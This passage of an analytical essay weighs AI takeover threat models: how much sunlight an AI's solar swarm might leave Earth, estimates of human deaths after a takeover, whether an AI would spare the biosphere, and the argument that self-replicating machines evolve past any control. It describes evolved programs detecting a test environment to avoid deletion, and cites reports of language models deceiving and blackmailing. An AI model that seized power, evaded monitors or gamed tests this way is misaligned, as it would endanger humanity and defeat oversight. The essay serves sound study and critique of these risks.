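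r/d = (6.4 × 10⁶) / (1.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵

of the sphere. That is nearly 100,000 times the share for the moving gap, because the ring is open along the Earth's whole path even though the Earth is only ever at one point on it.

Both figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is more than 100 times as wide as the Earth. For the whole disc of the Sun to be visible from Earth, the gap in a swarm at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across. Most of the light passing through it would miss the Earth.

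| Opening in the swarm | Share of sunlight lost if the Sun were a point | Share lost with the real Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Gap that follows the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ ($77 of Arnault's fortune) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ ($2.3 million) |
| Ring left open all year | 4 × 10⁻⁵ ($7 million) | 0.7% ($1.3 billion) |

The builders could recover most of the stray light with more collectors further out, which would bring the loss of sunlight back towards the lowest figure. But they would have to build those extra collectors for the Earth's sake, and an AI that would give up a billionth of its sunlight might refuse to give up 0.7%.

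The AI would also have to direct the swarm's waste heat away from the Earth. If the swarm radiated that heat evenly, the infrared and the sunlight together would far exceed the limit for a runaway greenhouse. And the AI would have to keep clearing the gap, because old collectors would fail, drift and start to block it.

The AI might not want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks this is unlikely, because a company whose AI was content with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. He adds that even a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a successor that wasn't lazy. This is a good reason to expect some AI system to be ambitious, but a weaker reason to expect the AI that ends up in charge to be, because companies could no longer replace an unambitious AI that had already taken over.

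### When a little concern is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that for an AI to keep people alive and well, "it has to care about us at least a little". Ryan Greenblatt agrees in Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, but he thinks a little concern is fairly likely and would often be enough.

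Greenblatt thinks the main disadvantage to an AI of sparing people is delay. An AI that plans to settle other galaxies would lose a few by starting late, because the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach. But moving everyone into shelters would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach.

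Paul Christiano had made a similar argument in reply to Soares. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more to protect the environment and honour gods they doubt exist. Christiano thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he criticised Soares for not explaining why the chance was so much higher than 1%. He was more worried about rival AI systems at war, for which even a few days' delay might be too risky.

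Greenblatt suggests that an AI might pick up some concern for people in training, or might keep them alive because others would give it something in return. These trading partners could be aliens that it expects to meet one day. They could also be beings that it will never meet, if each side does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same (philosophers call this acausal trade). In later discussion he gave trade slightly more weight than kindness.

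His estimate starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive would fail. The AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, it might be racing other AI systems, or it might simply never get round to something so unimportant to it. The chance that a slight motive exists and works is therefore

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

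or about 70%. He raises this a little because some AI systems might care a good deal more, and others might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He adds two other causes of death:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
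| The AI wants to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | With extinction included, about 25% of people die on average |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of deaths is therefore

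0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half of everyone alive. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. These are also chances given a takeover, so someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 10% would put the chance of extinction by this route at 2.5%.

### Doubts about the 85%

The result depends heavily on the first number, 85%. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance of any concern at no more than 10 to 15%, most of it from trade with aliens. The reader gave only about 1% to concern learned in training, because people who could make an AI care about humans for their own sake would probably have prevented the takeover too. If we use 12% instead of 85%, people survive industrial growth in only about 10% of takeovers.

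Nobody can yet measure how likely a superintelligence would be to leave the Earth alone. Developers train AI systems on huge amounts of text written by people who care about each other, so it would be surprising if the systems learned none of that concern. But an AI that had seized power would already have ignored what most people want, which is evidence that its concern is weak or strange.

Another critic questioned what "slight" concern means. Suppose an AI values a living Earth half as much as a galaxy, and must give up one galaxy to preserve the Earth. It will take the galaxy, even if it expects to have billions of others. The galaxy being a small share of its resources saves the Earth only if the AI sets aside some resources for things it cares less about, or values each extra galaxy less. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant being willing to give up such a share. He observed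 that humans often behave this way, since few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. This definition makes his argument consistent, but it also makes the 85% a stronger claim than it first appears.

Soares accepts that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build a version it likes better. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another of the book's supplements, he and Yudkowsky argue that an AI that found humans more interesting than anything else would probably treat them horribly. Greenblatt's estimate includes some of this danger in its 8% chance that an AI with plans for people causes many deaths.

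John Clark Levin thinks an AI takeover is unlikely to kill only part of humanity. He argues that people who learned the oceans were about to boil would fight desperately, so an AI would either lose or have a strong reason to kill them all. He expects about 89% of people to die if an AI takes over. Greenblatt points out that human coups usually kill few people, though the leaders of a coup want a population to rule and an AI might not.

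### Saving people without saving nature

Greenblatt's estimates are about people, who could survive even if almost nothing else does. He says an AI with a very slight motive to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere, while keeping people in shelters. Or it might scan their brains and run them as software, which he calls uploading. He thinks uploading would take the smallest share of the AI's resources, perhaps a trillionth. Sheltering people would take more, and preserving the Earth would take the most, though probably still less than a billionth.

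Suppose an AI would give up one part in ten billion of its resources for humanity. If building shelters takes half that amount and preserving the Earth requires five times the full amount, the AI will build the shelters and use the rest of the planet. It would do more only if it also cared about nature, or about what people wanted as well as whether they were alive.

Greenblatt doesn't count uploading as death if the person agrees to it, or would agree after reflection. His 75% chance of avoiding extinction therefore includes some futures with no human bodies, and it can't be used as an estimate of the chance that forests or whales survive.

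People living in shelters would preserve a small part of the biosphere without trying to. Each person carries tens of trillions of bacteria, and they might also grow crops. Total biosphere loss would therefore be impossible as long as people with bodies lived on Earth, however barren the land outside. People uploaded to computers would not preserve other life in this way.

An AI might instead kill people for its own safety but spare other species, since only people could sabotage power stations or build a rival AI. If it used a disease that infected only humans, the fate of other species would depend on where it then put its industry. Its factories would start out on Earth, so sparing the planet would mean some delay. In later discussion Greenblatt guessed that growing mainly in space would delay it by less than three years, and probably less than one.

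### Reasons to keep a biosphere

An AI might want to keep living things for study. Biologists have named only about two million species, and several times as many may be undiscovered. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would save anything, because an AI could put the same matter and energy to more interesting uses. It might also keep records of living things and destroy the originals. Curiosity would be a good reason to survey life thoroughly before destroying it, but afterwards the AI might learn more from simulations, which it could run many times under different conditions.

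A more promising reason is that the AI might later regret the loss. Chakrabarti (2025) makes this case in an open letter to future AI systems, meant to be included in their training data. It updates a 2023 letter by James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller. Chakrabarti argues that an AI should expect to learn a great deal, so it should preserve humanity and the biosphere in case it finds a use for them. The AI might be able to recreate an ecosystem, but that could take more resources than leaving the original alone.

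This is quasi-option value, with the AI as the planner and the Earth as the valley. If preserving the Earth uses a billionth of the AI's resources, a one-in-a-million chance that the Earth will turn out to be worth a thousandth of them is enough to justify it. But a capable AI would try to keep its goals fixed, so it would expect to learn new facts without changing what it wanted. An AI that wanted only paperclips could discover that aliens would trade for a living planet, but it would not expect to find that it valued whales for their own sake. The AI would also have to compare the Earth with everything else it might regret destroying, including the untouched surface of Mercury.

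Chakrabarti also suggests that aliens might trust an AI more if it had treated its makers well, and that the AI might be inside a simulation designed to test it. These possibilities are hard to rule out, but it is just as hard to draw conclusions from them, because a simulation could also be designed to reward fast expansion, and aliens might not care about life on Earth. An AI that could hide what it had done might also win the aliens' trust without preserving anything.

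An AI might also learn from humans to value nature for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* that human concern for nature is patchy. People campaign for pandas, but few noticed when the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out. Many would gladly eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. With better technology, people might alter the screwworm fly so that its larvae no longer eat living animals. An AI with a similar concern for nature might keep some species and redesign others according to tastes nobody can predict.

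That would still be much better for life than indifference. Even with their patchy concern, people have protected about 17% of the world's land. The Earth makes up about 0.2% of the mass of the planets, so an AI that set aside even half as large a share of that mass could spare the whole Earth. But people tend to protect land they have little other use for, and the Earth would be the most useful planet to an AI whose factories were already here.

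Concern for animals might even be a reason not to preserve existing ecosystems. *Welfare biology and AI* suggests that an AI aiming to reduce suffering might design gentler ecosystems, or keep none at all if it shared Horta's doubts and concluded that most wild lives were not worth living.

### Restoring life from records

If an AI kept a record of every genome, the loss of the biosphere might seem reversible. The records would be cheap. Suppose there are ten million species of animals, plants and fungi, with an average of a billion letters of DNA each. At two bits a letter, one genome from each would take up

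10⁷ × 10⁹ × 2 / 8 = 2.5 × 10¹⁵ bytes

which would fit on about a hundred large hard drives. Microbes might need several hundred times as much space, because there could be as many as a trillion species, but that would still be trivial for an AI with the resources of a planet.

A genome does nothing without a cell to read it. When Craig Venter's team made a bacterium with a synthetic genome in 2010, they had to put the genome into a living cell of a related species. If every cell on Earth had died, the AI would first have to build one from non-living parts, which nobody has done. A superintelligence might manage it, particularly if it had studied living cells in detail before they died. Frozen seeds and cells would make the job much easier, as long as something kept them cold.

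Animals also need things that are not in their genes. A mammal needs a womb, or a machine that does the same job, and the right gut microbes. Many animals also learn from their elders. When conservationists returned whooping cranes to the eastern United States, they led the young birds south with small aircraft because there were no older cranes to show them the way. If an AI had recorded only DNA, what animals learn from one another, such as the songs of whales, would be lost after the animals died out.

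Ecosystems would take even longer to restore. Someone would have to rebuild the soils, release species in an order that allowed each to find food, and wait centuries for forests to mature. If the machines had boiled the oceans, the steam would have to condense first. The result might satisfy a person who wanted forests and whales to exist, but it would not bring back the individual animals that had died.

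Good records could even make the destruction more likely. Suppose an AI needs 1 unit of resources to preserve the biosphere and 50 units to restore it from records, and there is a 1% chance that the AI will ever want it back. Destroying the biosphere and keeping the records then uses 0.5 units on average, half as much as preservation. Without records, restoration would be impossible, so the AI would have more reason to be careful. Chakrabarti asks an AI that is determined to destroy the biosphere to make sure it can restore it before doing so. The request makes sense for an AI that might change its mind later, but it could make a hesitant AI more willing to go ahead.

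Whether the loss could be reversed also depends on who survives. If people survived in shelters with access to the records and enough industry, they might restore life on Earth over centuries. If only the AI survived, restoration would depend on a machine that had already decided it could do without living things, though it might change its plans if it found a buyer. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it possible that an AI would one day sell its records of Earth to aliens, who might run digital copies of the people in them, though it is debatable whether those people would then have survived.

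## The argument that machine ecosystems must displace organic life

Even an AI that wanted to protect life on Earth would eventually destroy it, according to an argument called substrate-needs convergence. The philosopher Forrest Landry devised the argument, and Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo have explained and defended it. A substrate is the material something is made of, which is silicon and metal for a computer and mostly water and carbon compounds for an animal. *Substrate Needs Convergence* (Petillo, 2024) describes machines that slowly evolve towards expanding themselves until the Earth is "uninhabitable for biological life".

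Torres thought that a superintelligence could destroy the biosphere, but Landry thinks that any self-sufficient AI will. Such an AI, which nobody has built, could run the mines, power stations and chip plants it depends on without human help. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, from March 2023, records Landry's view that general AI would end all life permanently, and that the risk over the coming millennia could hardly be lower than 99.99%.

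### The steps

Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024) sets out the argument in nine steps, which come down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A self-sufficient AI consists of many parts, which change as it learns, repairs itself and builds replacements.
2. Parts whose effects help them to last or multiply become more common, whatever goals the AI began with.
3. Machines need conditions that organic life cannot bear, and they would win any competition with it.
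4. No control system can track and correct enough of these effects to keep the machines to their original goals.
5. Therefore the machines will eventually destroy all biological life as a side effect.

Suppose that an AI that cares about rivers runs a million factories, which build new factories and pass on their software. The software in one of them learns to put its pollution sensor where the water is always clean. That factory then spends less on filters, so its line grows 1% faster per generation than the rest. Polluting factories will equal clean ones in number after

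n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390 generations

or about 116 years if a generation takes a month. The AI never chose to pollute the rivers, and neither did any of its factories.

Landry's argument differs from the argument that an AI would seize the Earth's resources mainly in that it requires only selection, not an AI that plans. Landry says the machines could be a tenth as intelligent as people. Selection acted on the first living cells even though they had no desire to reproduce, because only those that could reproduce left descendants. Cyanobacteria likewise filled the air with oxygen without planning to.

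People would start the process themselves. Companies already prefer chips that last longer and tools that need fewer workers, and chip plants keep people away from the most delicate work because dust and moisture would ruin it. Competition between companies and between armies would push owners to automate more, until the machines could build and repair each other. Landry's interviewer, Jim Rutt, asked whether people could refuse to let machines run their own supply chains. Landry thought that would work for a while, but that small lapses would add up.

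### Copying and learning

Selection requires differences between copies, but computers can copy data almost perfectly, because a short check value calculated from a file shows whether the file has changed. With a 256-bit check value, a random error has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of going undetected. An AI could therefore copy a list of its goals for billions of years without a random error.

In the discussion under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Ellen accepts that error correction works for individual bits and that backups work well in aircraft, whose software does not constantly change, but doubts that the same methods would work for a large neural network or a fully automated economy. These systems learn, so their software is supposed to change. A check value can show that something has changed but not whether the change is harmful.

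That is a good answer to anyone who thinks accurate copying settles the matter, but it doesn't show that everything has to keep changing. An AI could freeze the software that protects forests and let the rest learn. It could also stop improving itself, as a reader called Dakara suggested to Petillo in *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*. Petillo asked when such a system would stop being a superintelligence, since machines have to modify themselves to cope with a changing world. Dakara didn't mind what it was called, as long as the outcome was good.

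A similar problem affects Roman Yen's *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's work for general readers. Yen defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a machine that can expand itself and has no limits on the decisions it makes. A critic replied that nobody has to build an AI like that. If the theory covers only machines that cannot restrain their own development, engineers may be able to build other kinds.

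Variation also need not produce the outcome that natural selection would. Seedless bananas can hardly reproduce without people, yet they grow all over the tropics because farmers decide which plants to copy. An AI could likewise choose to copy clean factories over fast-growing ones, provided it could tell them apart.

### Controlling enough

Ellen agrees with several readers that the argument depends mostly on the premise about control. No AI could control every effect of its actions, but it may not have to. If inspectors closed just one in a hundred of the polluting factories in each generation, the growth of the polluting line relative to the others would be

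1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999

and it would slowly die out.

However, inspectors can close only the factories they catch, and the ones they miss will keep multiplying. Some weeds in rice fields have come to look like rice because farmers pulled up the ones that didn't. Ellen expects error correction to have the same effect on machines, removing the harmful variants it can detect and leaving room for those it can't. This is probably the best point in the argument's favour. It means a fixed test gets less reliable the longer people use it, though inspectors can change the test.

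Petillo defends the premise by comparing two physical systems. The pressure of a gas is easy to predict because the random movements of its molecules average out, while the paths of three bodies orbiting each other are hard to predict because small errors grow exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, an AI could not foresee the results of its actions. But control doesn't require long-range prediction if the controller can keep making corrections. For example, the James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable path shaped by the gravity of the Sun and the Earth, and engineers keep it on course by firing its thrusters briefly every few weeks.

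Landry relies on Rice's theorem, a mathematical result that no program can examine every possible program and always say correctly whether it has some given property of behaviour, such as ever stopping. Being safe is also a property of behaviour, so no program can sort all possible AI systems into safe and unsafe ones. But the theorem concerns all possible programs, and engineers can limit themselves to programs they know how to check. For example, it is easy to check that a program that only adds two numbers will stop. Yen concedes that such checks are possible for certain programs, but replies that nobody could restrict an AGI to writing only those, a claim that follows from Yen's definition of AGI and not from Rice's theorem.

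Rutt made a related objection in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*. Engineers cannot guarantee that a bridge will never fall down, but they can make the risk small enough to accept. Landry replied that engineers can model a bridge, whereas to keep an AI safe they would have to

- know what goes into it;
- model how it works;
- predict what it will do;
- judge whether that is safe;
- prevent it if it isn't.

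Landry thinks they cannot do any of the five well enough. Rutt suggested sending a language model a million test questions and studying the answers. Landry agreed that this could work while the questions stayed similar, but not once the model's answers began to affect its later inputs. This happens, for example, when a company trains a new model on web pages that quote the old one.

Feedback of this kind does make old test results less useful. But Landry also claims that people have no information at all about what such a system will be like in the distant future, which is hard to reconcile with being certain that it will kill everything. One could answer that we can sometimes predict how a process will end without being able to predict its course, as when a gas spreads to fill a room. That is a reasonable defence, but if such regularities exist, an AI trying to protect life could use them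 too.

Petillo later offered a rough formula for the dispute:

y = xᵃ − xᵇ

Here x is the AI's capability and y is its effect on the world, where positive values are good. The exponent a is how fast the power of the control system grows with capability, and b is how fast the range of things it has to control grows. If a is 2 and b is 3, an AI with a capability of 10 has an effect of 100 − 1,000, or −900. If a is 3 and b is 2, the effect is +900.

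Ellen expects b to be larger, because each new part can interact with all the existing ones. Among 1,000 parts there are 499,500 possible pairs, and many more possible groups. But designers can reduce the number of pairs to 5,000 by letting each part interact with only ten others. The formula clarifies the disagreement but can't settle it, because nobody has measured a or b for any real system.

### A barrier that must never fail

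Yen argues that organic life could survive only behind a barrier separating it from the machine ecosystem. The machines would have to maintain this barrier because people would be too weak to do so. It would also have to stay perfect forever, since a single pinhole could let through a self-copying machine that would consume everything inside.

Dakara proposed a hundred layers of defence that monitor one another, so that evolution would have to break them all at once. Even ten layers might be enough. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, all ten would fail together in an average of one year in ten billion. They would have a 50% chance of avoiding this for about seven billion years, which is longer than the Earth will remain habitable. But if there were also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a shared flaw disabled every layer, they would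 have a 50% chance of lasting only about 690 years. The proposal therefore depends largely on whether one AI can build defences that do not share its own blind spots.

Landry's example of a failed defence is the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024. Stricter checks introduced after two earlier crashes had missed a series of small oversights. The example shows that control sometimes fails, but not that failures build up until every aircraft crashes. Nobody died, and inspectors then checked the other aircraft of that type. Yen's pinhole need not be fatal either, because a single escaped machine is much easier to destroy than a billion of its descendants.

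### What machines need

According to Yen, carbon's chemical reactions mostly take place between −100 and 500°C, and those of silicon compounds between 500 and 3,000°C. Machines would also be better off without oxygen, which causes rust. But only making the parts requires this heat, and it can stay inside a furnace. Chip plants already operate in towns full of people and trees, and the finished chips run well at room temperature.

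Yen admits that carbon-based machines would still compete with living things for materials and space. The real conflict would then come from endless growth and its waste heat, whatever the machines were made of. Selection might help that growth continue on a hot planet, because machines that tolerated heat would outlast the others.

If oxygen and water harm machines, the Moon and the asteroids should suit them better than the Earth does. This weakens the case for displacement but doesn't eliminate it, because the first self-sufficient machines would be on Earth and could spread elsewhere without leaving it, just as life has spread to new places without leaving the old ones. Petillo thinks that sceptics have to explain why any part of the biosphere would stay off limits forever, but they would need to do so only if they claimed that life was sure to survive. Landry has the burden of proof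 for claiming that life is sure to die, and sceptics can doubt that claim without making the opposite one.

Yen also argues that machines would have no reason to maintain the barrier, because people could offer them nothing in return. Machines would do physical and intellectual work better than people, and would have no use for human reproduction. A critic answered that this only restates the usual alignment problem, since an AI that cared about people would not need anything in return. Landry replied that two kinds of being can stay aligned only to the extent that they share a metabolism, meaning that they live on the same things in the same way. Ecology gives little support to this claim, because species with very similar needs are often each other's fiercest competitors. People also raise and kill pigs for food, although the two species have similar metabolisms.

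Neither Petillo's nine steps nor Yen's summary explains how the machines would kill microbes deep in the rock. In 500 years, heat from the surface would reach only about 125 metres down, so the machines would have to dig for the microbes or keep the surface hot for far longer. As it stands, the argument supports the collapse of complex life better than the loss of all life.

### An AI that sees the danger

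If people can work out that a friendly AI would turn into a threat, the AI could work it out too. One of Petillo's readers told a story about a villager who is bitten by a werewolf and learns he will kill everyone at the next full moon. If he loved his village, he would kill himself first, and if he were more capable, he would also make sure no werewolf ever bit anyone again. An aligned superintelligence might similarly shut itself down and prevent anyone from building another.

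Landry objected that the story assumes the AI is aligned and stays aligned long enough to act. An AI that found lasting alignment impossible might also give up on it and pursue some other goal. But the argument is supposed to hold whatever values the AI starts with, so critics may assume good ones. An AI that cared about people at the start could act immediately, and the conclusion would then be false even if everything Landry says about evolution were true. Companies might still build an AI that cared too little to shut itself down.

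Aligned machines could also stay on and police the others. Petillo compares this to the way the immune system destroys most cancerous cells but misses some that go on to kill the body. Size alone doesn't make the task hopeless, since elephants have dozens of times as many cells as people yet seem to die of cancer less often. But elephants evolved their defences because cancer kills elephants. A defence that protected only forests and people would do nothing for the machines that had to maintain it, so Ellen expects selection to remove it. Petillo makes a similar point about industry, arguing that people have a lasting reason not to ruin the natural world because they depend on it, while machines would not depend on it.

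### Is there a proof?

Landry says that mathematics and physics rule out lasting control. Petillo claims only that the argument is plausible, and says that proving the premise about control is "beyond the scope" of the post. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen did not give one and replied that the proof would rely on unfamiliar language, as Gödel's incompleteness theorems did, and that discussing the formal reasoning was pointless until people understood the premises. Gödel published his theorems, however, so other mathematicians could check them.

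Rice's theorem is formal, but it isn't about evolution, factories or forests. Petillo's formula has two unknown exponents. The nine steps are written in ordinary language, and nobody in these exchanges derives the premise about control from anything simpler. A person who is 90% sure of each of the four premises, and thinks they are independent, should be about 66% sure that all four are true, which is much lower than Landry's 99.99%.

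The argument has circulated mainly in podcasts and forum posts. Petillo's first post drew 46 comments, while the next four posts, including two from 2025, drew only four comments in total. Some early readers found the argument plausible but doubted that small errors must add up. Ellen names Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the calculation about dismantling Mercury, as one of two people with the patience to work through it. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025), Sandberg discusses tensions between technology and the biosphere, a much broader subject than Landry's claim.

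Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) use evolutionary ideas for a different purpose in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, where they call AGI an "endogenous evolutionary shock". Unlike Landry, who starts from what machines physically need, they start from how machines learn from human behaviour and from reports of language models that deceive, threaten or blackmail people.

Most work on alignment is about how to give an AI good goals. Petillo's posts add that a system which is safe at first must also stay safe as it grows and changes, for as long as it exists. This more modest idea deserves wider attention, and one can accept it without believing that lasting safety is impossible.

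### Time scale and tests

One reader suspected that the argument works only over infinite time, when everything possible eventually happens, but Petillo denied this. Landry expects people to hand over their role within two or three generations, and the environmental damage to appear over hundreds of years. Ellen reports a more definite estimate from Landry, that machines would destroy whole ecosystems in less than 500 years, but no calculation accompanies it. Any such estimate depends on how strong selection is and how fast the machines copy themselves. In the factory example, an advantage of 0.1% instead of 1% would lengthen the time from 116 years to more than 1,100.

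Researchers can study parts of the argument safely with small programs that copy themselves inside a computer. The computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop such programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that had sped up. The programs evolved to detect the test environment and stop copying while in it, so they avoided deletion and then multiplied quickly outside. He eventually succeeded by measuring how fast they copied in their normal environment.

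Ellen could cite the first half of that story, and a critic could cite the second. A more informative experiment would use larger and more varied programs and record how much effort it took to keep a harmful but advantageous trait rare. It would be evidence for the premise about control if that effort grew faster than the programs' abilities in one design after another, and evidence against it if a modest effort kept the trait rare for many thousands of generations while the programs continued to learn.
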